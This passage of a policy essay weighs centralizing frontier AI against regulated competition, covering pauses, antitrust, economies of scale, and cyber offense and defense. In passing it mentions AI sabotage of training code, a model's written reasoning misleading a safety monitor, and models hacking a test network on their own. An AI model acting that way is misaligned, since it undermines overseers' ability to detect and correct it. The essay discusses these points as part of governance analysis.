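These median estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers keep the waiting periods throughout the takeoff. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After seeing the numbers, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

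This is modest evidence for Premise 3. A developer with rivals can pause, but Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended for the industry. A critic could reply that Anthropic was only experimenting, and Amodei did say the wait might grow.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to slow down together also have to worry about competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly could count as one. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. But Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

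Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeks triple damages and an order to stop. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

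Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. An agreement that slows everyone could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Gan suggests treating agreements about research pace and safety differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

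A single project would avoid this problem once it existed, since it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement to slow down. But antitrust law also covers mergers, so the companies would need the government's approval to combine. A government willing to approve or create a monopoly could more simply require the existing companies to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist* don't object to the companies asking for regulation, and part of their complaint is that no agency ordered the slowdown. The antitrust obstacle is therefore a reason to slow down through a public rule rather than a private agreement, but hardly a reason to merge the companies instead.

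### Whether a single project would pause

Premise 4 claims both that a project with no domestic competitors could stop and that it would. Such a project could stop without losing customers to a domestic rival, but whether it would depends on who runs it and what they fear.

A national project would still have foreign rivals. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In his November essay, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone with these views might run a national project cautiously, but only until China caught up.

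The lead might not be long enough. It may be only a few months, judging by the British estimate mentioned earlier. In Gan's model, even a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resume it as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

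Strong defense makes it less dangerous to give up a lead, because a country in second place can still protect itself. The leader can therefore spend most of its lead on safety without risking conquest, as long as its AI remains comparable to its rival's. If it paused for three years while its rival continued, its defenses might stop working, and it would no longer be in a defense-favoring world. Even with strong defense, a short pause is therefore safer than a long one, unless the rival pauses too.

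The project's purpose is another obstacle to slowing down. Suppose Congress creates the program its advisory commission recommended, with the goal of reaching AGI first. When the program is three months from that goal, its safety team asks for a year's delay. The director would have to tell the president that the program should stop doing what Congress created it to do. Staff hired for their eagerness to win might also be slow to report reasons to stop.

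Political pressure could help or hinder a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump, global competition and the companies' desire for profit among the obstacles. Trump might not let a project under him pause. But Berkowitz reports that by September many legislators were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to force a pause. After a frightening accident, a government might stop its own project faster than it could pass a law to stop several companies.

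As a private monopoly, the project would face less political pressure but have weaker reasons to stop. The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* keeps going until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain. It ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it may stop long after the public would want it to.

Even a well-run project would need to know where to stop. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that developers can use for AI research, partly because people will disagree about how risky each model is. A merger wouldn't settle that disagreement, though it would give one group the authority to decide.

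### How national projects affect the race with China

A national project would remove competition within the United States but could make competition with China worse. If China responded by centralizing too, there would be two large government-backed projects. Gan's figures for two racing labs suggest this could still be safer than three. But the model describes companies competing for a commercial prize, and governments might compete harder because they also care about prestige and military power.

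Announcing a project as a way to win would make a rival less willing to believe that the project would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, such low trust is enough to make both sides race to disaster. A government would also want to hide the project's progress from spies, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Some measures that protect model weights could therefore make an agreement with China less likely.

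Having one project in each country could also make negotiation easier. Two governments that control all their frontier research have fewer sites to inspect, and neither has to persuade its own companies to comply. Amodei compares limits on the speed of AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The governments that signed those treaties controlled their own weapons, while the US government doesn't directly control what AI companies develop. But it could get much of that control by regulating them, without the alarm that a national project might cause.

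A single project would have no foreign rival only if it were international and included China. It could then pause for as long as its members were willing to wait. But it would require more trust between the US and China than a shared speed limit would, because they would have to build the most powerful AI together. MAGIC, the proposed global consortium, comes close to this idea, but Forethought's founding coalition leaves China out.

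## Economies of scale in compute and talent

A single project might also be cheaper than several, because competing developers pay for much of the same work more than once. People use this to argue that AI will become so expensive that only one developer survives, whatever anyone decides, or that developers should pool computing power and researchers because a merged project would make better use of them. If the first claim is right, the only remaining question is what kind of single project to have. Otherwise, supporters of pooling still have to show that its benefits outweigh what is lost by having only one project.

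### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. Frontier AI has a similar cost structure. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a very large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller one for adapting it to each use, and a relatively low cost for running it.

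Suppose a training run costs 100 and serving customers costs almost nothing. If customers pay 250 in total, two developers that split the market evenly get 125 each and make a profit of 25. Three developers would get about 83 each and lose money. A second developer can survive if total revenue exceeds 200. Forethought uses the ratio of revenue to cost to argue that economies of scale lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one.

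The market in this example is still a natural monopoly, since a lone developer would pay for one training run instead of two. The 100 spent on the second run is wasted unless the second developer adds something, such as better ideas or pressure on the first to improve. If competition makes the technology worth at least 100 more to its users, the second run is worth paying for.

The threshold of 200 is optimistic, though. Competition usually lowers prices, so total revenue may fall when a second developer enters. If it falls from 250 to 180, each developer gets 90, and one of them will probably leave. Developers also rarely split a market evenly. If the leader takes 70%, total revenue must reach about 333 for the other developer to pay for its training run.

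Training costs have also been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that continues, the number of equal developers the market can support depends on how quickly revenue grows:

| Year | Cost of a training run | Revenue, doubling yearly | Developers supported | Revenue, quadrupling yearly | Developers supported |
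|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 250 | 2 | 250 | 2 |
| Next year | 300 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| The year after | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4 |

Korinek and Vipra call the rising cost "a growing force towards natural monopoly" but don't know whether costs or profits will grow faster. They think the rising cost helps explain several deals in 2024 in which large companies absorbed smaller ones without formally buying them. Microsoft, for example, hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a license.

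### Revenue and costs in 2026

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which covers the company's October 2026 filing to go public. At the end of 2025, the company was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08.

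This resembles Forethought's ratio of two, but Forethought compares the whole market's revenue with one developer's costs. Anthropic is only part of the market, and computing power is only part of its costs. After most other expenses, its adjusted operating margin for the half-year was 10%, so its own revenue could not have supported two companies like it.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending may already have fallen. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) cites press reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts its spending on computing power and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. That gives a ratio of about 1.7, though the two quarters' figures may not count exactly the same costs.

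OpenAI's position in 2025 was much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Investors were covering the difference, so the current number of developers doesn't show how many could survive on revenue from customers alone.

A bad year could force some of these companies out of the market. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and can't cancel contracts worth 70% of that total. Korinek and Vipra compare the industry to early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years until only one or a few were left. But they point out that AI lacks one of the main causes of that outcome. People joined social networks because their friends were there, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

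### How many developers are near the frontier

So far, the market for models is far from a monopoly. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models in July 2026, roughly the score of a market split equally among nine firms. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

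The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. Its customers probably shop around more than most people, so the true figure may be higher.

The chip industry is far more concentrated. Akimitsu gives a score of 8,100 for the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only one company makes those machines. These bottlenecks haven't produced a monopoly in AI models, because competing developers can buy or rent the same chips. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million because it rented most of its computing power.

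New developers can still catch up if they have enough money. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Entry has become much more expensive since then. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in all of 2023, less than it now spends in two weeks.

Open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones, which is another sign of competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, which Amazon had released two days before, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January.

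The measured lag depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train for questions they haven't seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. All these figures leave out whatever the leading companies have built but not released.

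Several developers are therefore within a year of the leader, but fewer are at the front. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks the leading models as of September 1, with closed models in the top four places and open models in the next four.

The market looks very different by country. Akimitsu's score for the nationality of frontier developers is above 5,500, about what it would be if two countries had equal shares. Even if rising costs left only one developer in each country, there would probably still be an American developer and a Chinese one.

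### Copying and self-improvement

AI developers that trail the leader stay close partly by copying it. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

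Copying keeps more developers in the market, but it also makes leading less profitable. Suppose a copier spends 20 to match a training run that cost the leader 100, then wins 60% of a market worth 240. The leader earns 96, less than it spent on training. Cheap copying could therefore leave many developers just behind the frontier and hardly any willing to pay to advance it.

The best argument that one developer will win anyway is what Korinek and Vipra call the "intelligence feedback loop," in which the company with the best internal models improves them fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Anthropic seems to take the idea seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making such self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

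Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last. Each increase in computing power has tended to bring smaller gains than the one before, and hardware and electricity may limit progress even if AI does all the research. If they are right, competitors will catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. Otherwise, the leader could get too far ahead for defenders to keep pace, which is a reason to limit its advantage, as Forethought proposes, rather than give it everyone else's computing power.

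Antitrust law also discourages, by default, the mergers that would create a monopoly. But it can't keep an unprofitable developer in business. Governments might override the law for national security reasons, although Forethought notes that they can instead work closely with AI companies through contracts and partnerships.

### Whether pooling would be better

Even if several developers can survive, merging them might still be a good idea.

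Premise 1: Competing developers repeat much of one another's research and training.

Premise 2: A single project would do this work only once.

Premise 3: It would use the savings to make AI safer.

Premise 4: The loss of competition would not cost more than the merger saved.

Conclusion: A single project would produce safer AI with the same money and people.

The savings could be large. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. If a rival spent at the same rate and half of its research repeated Anthropic's, the duplication would cost more than $4 billion a year.

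Premise 4 is harder to defend because nobody knows in advance which research will prove unnecessary. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google, and Korinek and Vipra note that the rapid rise of language models took Google by surprise. If Google had been running a single centralized project in 2018, it would have had the transformer but might still have put most of its computing power into something else.

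The bureaucracy that Forethought expects in a merged project would also use up some of the savings, though someone who wants AI to develop slowly might welcome it.

### Safety or speed

Premise 3 depends on what the project is for. Suppose five developers each have 100 units of computing power and use 5 for safety and 95 for capabilities. After a merger, the project has 500. If it keeps the same proportions, it uses 25 for safety, five times what each developer used, but it also uses 475 to build a more powerful system, which may need more than five times as much safety work. If the project instead built only what one developer would have built, it would use 95 for capabilities and have 405 left for safety.

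The director may find it easier to justify spending on capabilities than on safety. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, and Korinek and Vipra note that this makes investment decisions less uncertain. The gains from safety research are harder to predict. A director who asks for another 100 units for capabilities can show a graph of the expected improvement, while the head of safety may only be able to say that more work would help.

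It would help to know how developers divide their computing power today. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Pooling researchers has similar limits. Merging five safety teams doesn't create new researchers, and Korinek and Vipra note that training more takes years. The gain comes from ending duplicate work. Suppose each team has 40 people, half working on problems that all five teams study and half on problems that only their team studies. Together, the five teams accomplish what 120 people could without duplication. A single team of 200 could do up to two-thirds more, although some repetition is useful for catching mistakes.

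A merger could also drive people away. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. If OpenAI had been the only project, they could have stayed and argued or left frontier research, but couldn't have tried another approach with comparable resources.

Developers can get much of the benefit without merging by sharing safety research. If the five teams published their results promptly, most of the people repeating one another's work could move on to something else. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. Most AI companies shared their research on model design quite freely until ChatGPT came out in 2022, when competition made them more secretive.

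Some safety research is harder to share. Training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful, so a company may want to keep its improvements to itself. Other work requires access to unreleased models, which a company won't send to a competitor. Hosting outside evaluators, as Anthropic plans to do, might get around this. If other developers did the same, one group of specialists could work inside several companies and warn each about problems found at the others, as far as confidentiality allowed.

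### An argument for fewer developers

The argument from economies of scale doesn't depend on offense dominance. Training costs, duplicate research and the supply of researchers would be much the same if defense were easy.

But the argument is stronger for having a few developers than for having just one. In the example where each training run costs 100, going from five developers to two saves 300. Merging the last two saves only 100 more and removes the one competitor that could try a different idea or notice a mistake.

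The economies-of-scale argument is also mainly about efficiency, not security. Two car companies could make nearly the same case for merging their engine research. A government could spend the savings on defending hospitals and power stations, but in a defense-favoring world it can already afford adequate defenses. The savings reduce the risk of misaligned AI only if the people in charge spend them on safety, and they could choose to fund safety with a smaller budget too.

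## Whether strong defense itself needs coordination

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that defenders pay for good defenses and have them ready in time, which may not happen unless somebody organizes it. A government may not protect every hospital and power station even if it can afford to, and a hospital may hope that somebody else stops the attackers first.

Much of defense is a public good, so people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. When one company finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, every other user becomes safer for free. Each user therefore has a reason to leave the searching to others.

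### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The harm from this free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other cases, in which only the smallest effort counts or only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three cases to computer security.

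When ten companies rely on the same free software and use AI agents to search it for flaws, their security depends on their total effort. Suppose a successful attack would cost each company 100, a unit of searching costs 20, and x units reduce the chance of a successful attack to e^−x. A company acting alone stops when another unit would save it no more than it costs, which happens when 100e^−x = 20. This leaves a 20% chance of a successful attack, and the other nine companies have no reason to search further. If all ten decided together, they would count the full loss of 1,000 and keep searching until the chance was 2%.

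When ten cloud companies store copies of the same model's weights, security depends on the weakest link, because a thief needs to rob only one of them. Let x now be each company's spending on security, with the same costs and losses. Each company acting alone is willing to spend until the chance of theft falls to 20%, as long as it expects the others to do the same. They would choose the same level if they acted together, because any improvement requires all ten to spend more.

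The problem arises when one company cares less about theft than the others. If a theft would cost it only 25, it stops improving its security when the chance of theft is still 80%, and extra security at the other nine is wasted. If the ten decided together, they would choose a chance of about 22%. The nine could solve this by paying for the careless company's security. Bringing it up to their standard would cost 28, while each of the nine would gain about 32 after paying for its own improvements. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds a similar result in a more general model, where lowering even one contributor's costs benefits everyone.

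In the best-shot case, one success is enough for everybody, such as a vaccine designed with AI or a reliable test for whether an AI is sabotaging its work. The arithmetic is the same as for total effort, so one developer pays for the work and stops too early while the others wait for the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three cases on people and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding is least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot ones.

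Free riding can even decide which side wins. Varian adds an attacker to the model and compares each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the gain from success. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend as much as it can and the attacks continue.

Suppose a unit of effort costs the attacker 10 and success is worth 100, a cost-to-value ratio of 0.1. For one of the ten software users, the ratio is 20/100, or 0.2, which is worse than the attacker's. If all ten act as one, their ratio is 20/1,000, or 0.02, which is much better than the attacker's. The technology and its price are the same in both cases, so defense has the advantage in this example only if the users act together.

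### Why attackers may gain first

Even well-organized defenders may face a bad period before their spending pays off. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose models of rising investment came up earlier, explain why with a simple case. A piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so it expects to have

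A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, the result depends heavily on how hard both sides search:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both search thoroughly, the defender misses few flaws. Better AI has the same effect as more searching by both sides, so it could help attackers for a while and defenders afterwards. Defenders benefit sooner if AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them.

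The pattern requires that defenders can eventually cover every weak point, and that covering a weak point stops attacks there. Missile defense probably fails the first condition, because some interceptors always miss. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That means 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000, so matching the attacker's spending as the attack grows doesn't reduce the share that gets through. Software could also fail the first condition if programmers and their AI tools add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

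The model also treats everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender. Suppose instead that ten companies use the software, each finds 9 of the 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 90. If the companies keep their fixes to themselves, the attacker can use about 82 flaws against each of them. If they share fixes but search at random, they find about 61 different flaws between them, which leaves the attacker 35. If they also divide up the search so that no two look in the same place, they find 90 and leave the attacker 9, while spending the same amount as in the other two cases.

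Two newer models give less reason for optimism about the later stage. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can use AI to strengthen their attacks or to make the defender's AI less effective. The second use has no value until the defender invests, and its value grows as the defender invests more. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an arms race over rare failures of the whole financial system, and finds that the attacker's advantage compounds as both sides improve. It proposes changing the system's structure before an attack, which no bank can do alone.

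Stopping partway to strong defense could also be worse than it looks. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when attack has a moderate one, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. Hackers and hospitals aren't states, so the model is only weak evidence here, but it counts against assuming that every step toward better defense makes people safer.

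### Investing in defense on purpose

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, whose dispute with Kokotajlo about defense came up earlier, proposed deliberately speeding up defensive technology. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralized. People would put extra effort into technologies that protect, such as air filters, faster vaccines and software with mathematical proofs of its security, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Buterin sees this as an alternative to giving one authority control over everyone. But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce the right technologies by itself, and has helped design new ways to fund public goods.

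Bernardi and colleagues' work on societal adaptation is broader, because it includes laws and institutions as well as technology. They sort measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that repair the damage. For a hospital facing AI-assisted hackers, these might be prosecuting the hackers, patching its software and backing up its records.

A third approach is to give defenders early access, as Toner suggests and Z.ai briefly did. Its value depends on how long the head start lasts. In 2025, open models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in internal evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the gap has since narrowed.

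A head start may not be enough in biology, however long it lasts. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that work on defense can also help attackers, since the knowledge a model needs to counter a threat may also enable it to create that threat. Choosing which defenses to fund therefore takes some judgment about how else people could use them.

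The usual reply is that defense needs no central plan. Companies lose money when hackers get in, so they will pay for protection, and thousands of independent defenders will find more flaws than any central program could. Large technology companies do spend heavily on security, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that their customers get some of the benefit, but that many customers also run enough of their own software that they need to invest in security themselves.

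### Attack and defense in 2026

Recent results seem bad for defenders. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Eight months earlier, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

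Securing the network also seems to have taken much more effort than attacking it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the $168 leaves out the cost of developing the model, and a company can reuse a good security design on many networks.

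The test also measured only the attacker's side. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. A company with a similar model could have attacked its own network first and fixed the weaknesses it found, or used AI to watch for intruders. The result is strong evidence that AI has made attacks much easier, the first premise of the standard security argument, but weak evidence that defenders with comparable AI would lose.

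Defenders may find their AI harder to use, however. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that an attacker's AI can easily check whether it has succeeded, while a defender's often can't. The defender's AI also works on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as a hacker, so a person has to approve each step. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake for the idea that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

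The market reply has better evidence when it comes to finding flaws. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but it credits Anthropic, whose Glasswing program uses AI to look for flaws, with only about 0.5% of the total (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Most of the rest came from many separate researchers and companies, much as someone who trusts independent defenders would expect.

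VulnCheck also finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. If that share stays constant while the number of published flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The share is also hard to interpret because more organizations can now register flaws, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. For this reason, the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

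Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender discovers it, so any backlog of unfixed flaws would make defenders benefit later than in the model.

Some large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But users still have to install the fixes, and they may have little time. When attackers exploit a flaw, they usually start within days of its publication, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study each fix and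 find the flaw it repairs. Releasing a fix can therefore increase the risk to users who are slow to install it, even as it protects those who install it promptly.

That seems to be where attackers are now succeeding. In September, the NCSC had not seen attacks rise in step with the number of fixes, but by late November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the victims were mostly organizations that had neglected basic security. A separate NCSC announcement, *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

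Markets therefore seem good at finding flaws and at fixing rich companies' software, but much worse at protecting everyone else. This suggests that defense won't keep pace with attack everywhere unless someone pays to protect the weakest users or makes them pay for it themselves, though it doesn't show that defense must lose.

### The circularity argument

Someone who favors centralizing AI could now object to the whole method of supposing that defense keeps pace.

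Premise 1: Strong defense defeats or weakens several arguments for centralizing AI.

Premise 2: Defense will be strong only if defenders coordinate.

Premise 3: The coordination they need is itself a form of centralization.

Conclusion: Strong defense can't show that centralization is unnecessary.

The first two premises alone support a weaker conclusion, that strong defense can't show that coordination is unnecessary. Arguing that it can would be like closing a city's fire brigade because the city has few fires. Premise 2 may be too strong for large software companies, but it is plausible for hospitals, old power stations and vaccines. Anyone who opposes centralizing AI because defense will keep pace should also say who will organize and pay for that defense.

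Premise 3 is much weaker, because society can coordinate defense without centralizing AI development. Those who free ride on defense are mostly software users, hospitals and governments, and merging the AI developers would not make hospitals install security patches.

### What the defenders would have to agree on

We can test Premise 3 by asking what would solve each problem.

| What defenders need | Why they may not get it | What would help | Does it centralize AI? |
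|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flaws in shared software | Each user leaves the work to others | Public funding, or liability for whoever can prevent harm most cheaply | No |
| Basic security everywhere | One careless organization endangers the rest | Minimum standards, with subsidies for those who can't afford them | No |
| A vaccine or a test for sabotage | Everyone waits for someone else to pay | Public funding for a few good teams, with published results | No |
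| AI comparable to the attackers' | Developers may sell it late or charge too much | Rules that guarantee defenders access | Slightly |
| Time to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads | One early release ends the delay for everyone | A common rule or a single decision point | Yes, for releases |

The remedies in the first two rows come largely from Varian, who finds that the two cases call for different ones. When total effort matters, the law can make whoever can prevent an attack most cheaply pay for the harm to everyone else. When the weakest link matters, that kind of liability doesn't generally work, and a court or regulator has to set a standard of care and penalize only those who fall below it. Someone needs the authority to set and enforce that standard, but regulators already set safety standards for industries with many competing companies.

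Governments can also supply defense directly. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a program that NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as using AI agents to detect, analyze and respond to attacks. The government also intends it to find and fix weaknesses across public networks and critical infrastructure. The government doesn't have to develop the most advanced AI to do this, or stop anyone else from developing it, as long as somebody will sell it a good enough model.

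The best-shot row is the most favorable to a single project. If only the best vaccine or sabotage test matters, having five developers each build one seems wasteful, and a project with everyone's computing power might build the best. But under the theory, the cheapest provider should do the work, which requires knowing who that is. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, funding several teams makes a good result more likely. The government can do this through grants and prizes. If the problem is a misaligned AI, a test from a different developer is also more trustworthy.

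Defense comes closest to requiring centralization when defenders need time. Suppose a power company can shut down its control systems for repairs only once a year, and open models reach a dangerous level of hacking skill five months after the best closed ones. Even if the company has early access to the closed models from the first day, it could spend seven months exposed. To give the company the full year, every developer able to build such a model would have to hold it back for longer. A single refusal would end the delay, so this is a weakest-link problem among the developers.

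A merger would solve the coordination problem only within one country, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed. No government can impose a standard on all countries, but they may still be able to coordinate. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies goods where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones also help. It finds that states can design institutions that every member has an interest in obeying and that leave all members better off than acting alone. States with weak defenses would gain the most from such an arrangement. A state that expects to be the attacker would gain less, and might sign only if its own power stations were also at risk.

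The length of the delay would depend on the threat. A few months might be enough for most software, while vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation could take years. The circularity argument is therefore strongest for biology. There it adds to the earlier case for controlling the release of a few dangerous models, and it might extend that control to who may train them. Each new dangerous ability could require another delay, so the controlling body might have to be permanent even if every delay was temporary.

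## Regulated competition instead of a single project

A body with the power to delay dangerous models doesn't have to build any itself. Under regulated competition, several frontier developers keep working, but they must all follow the same safety rules. Supporters of a single project often compare it with today's loosely governed companies, which makes it look better than it would next to well-governed ones. Forethought thinks regulation could feasibly prevent the worst effects of racing between Western developers, but whether it could depends on what the rules contain.

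### The parts of a regulated market

The simplest part is a common rule on training or release, such as tests that every developer must finish before using a new model.

Tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of, so a regulator could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that nuclear power and aviation already use them. A developer that wants its model to write training code might argue that monitors would catch any sabotage. Outside reviewers could challenge that claim by showing that the model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic tested its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident.

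An audit checks whether a company does what it promised, while reviewers of a safety case judge whether the promise was good enough.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $8 billion to remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $5 trillion. The precaution would save society an expected $50 billion but the company only $5 billion, so the company would take the risk. If strong defense limited the damage to $400 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and its incentives would match society's. Liability therefore works better in a defense-favoring world, at least for harm that victims can trace to a developer.

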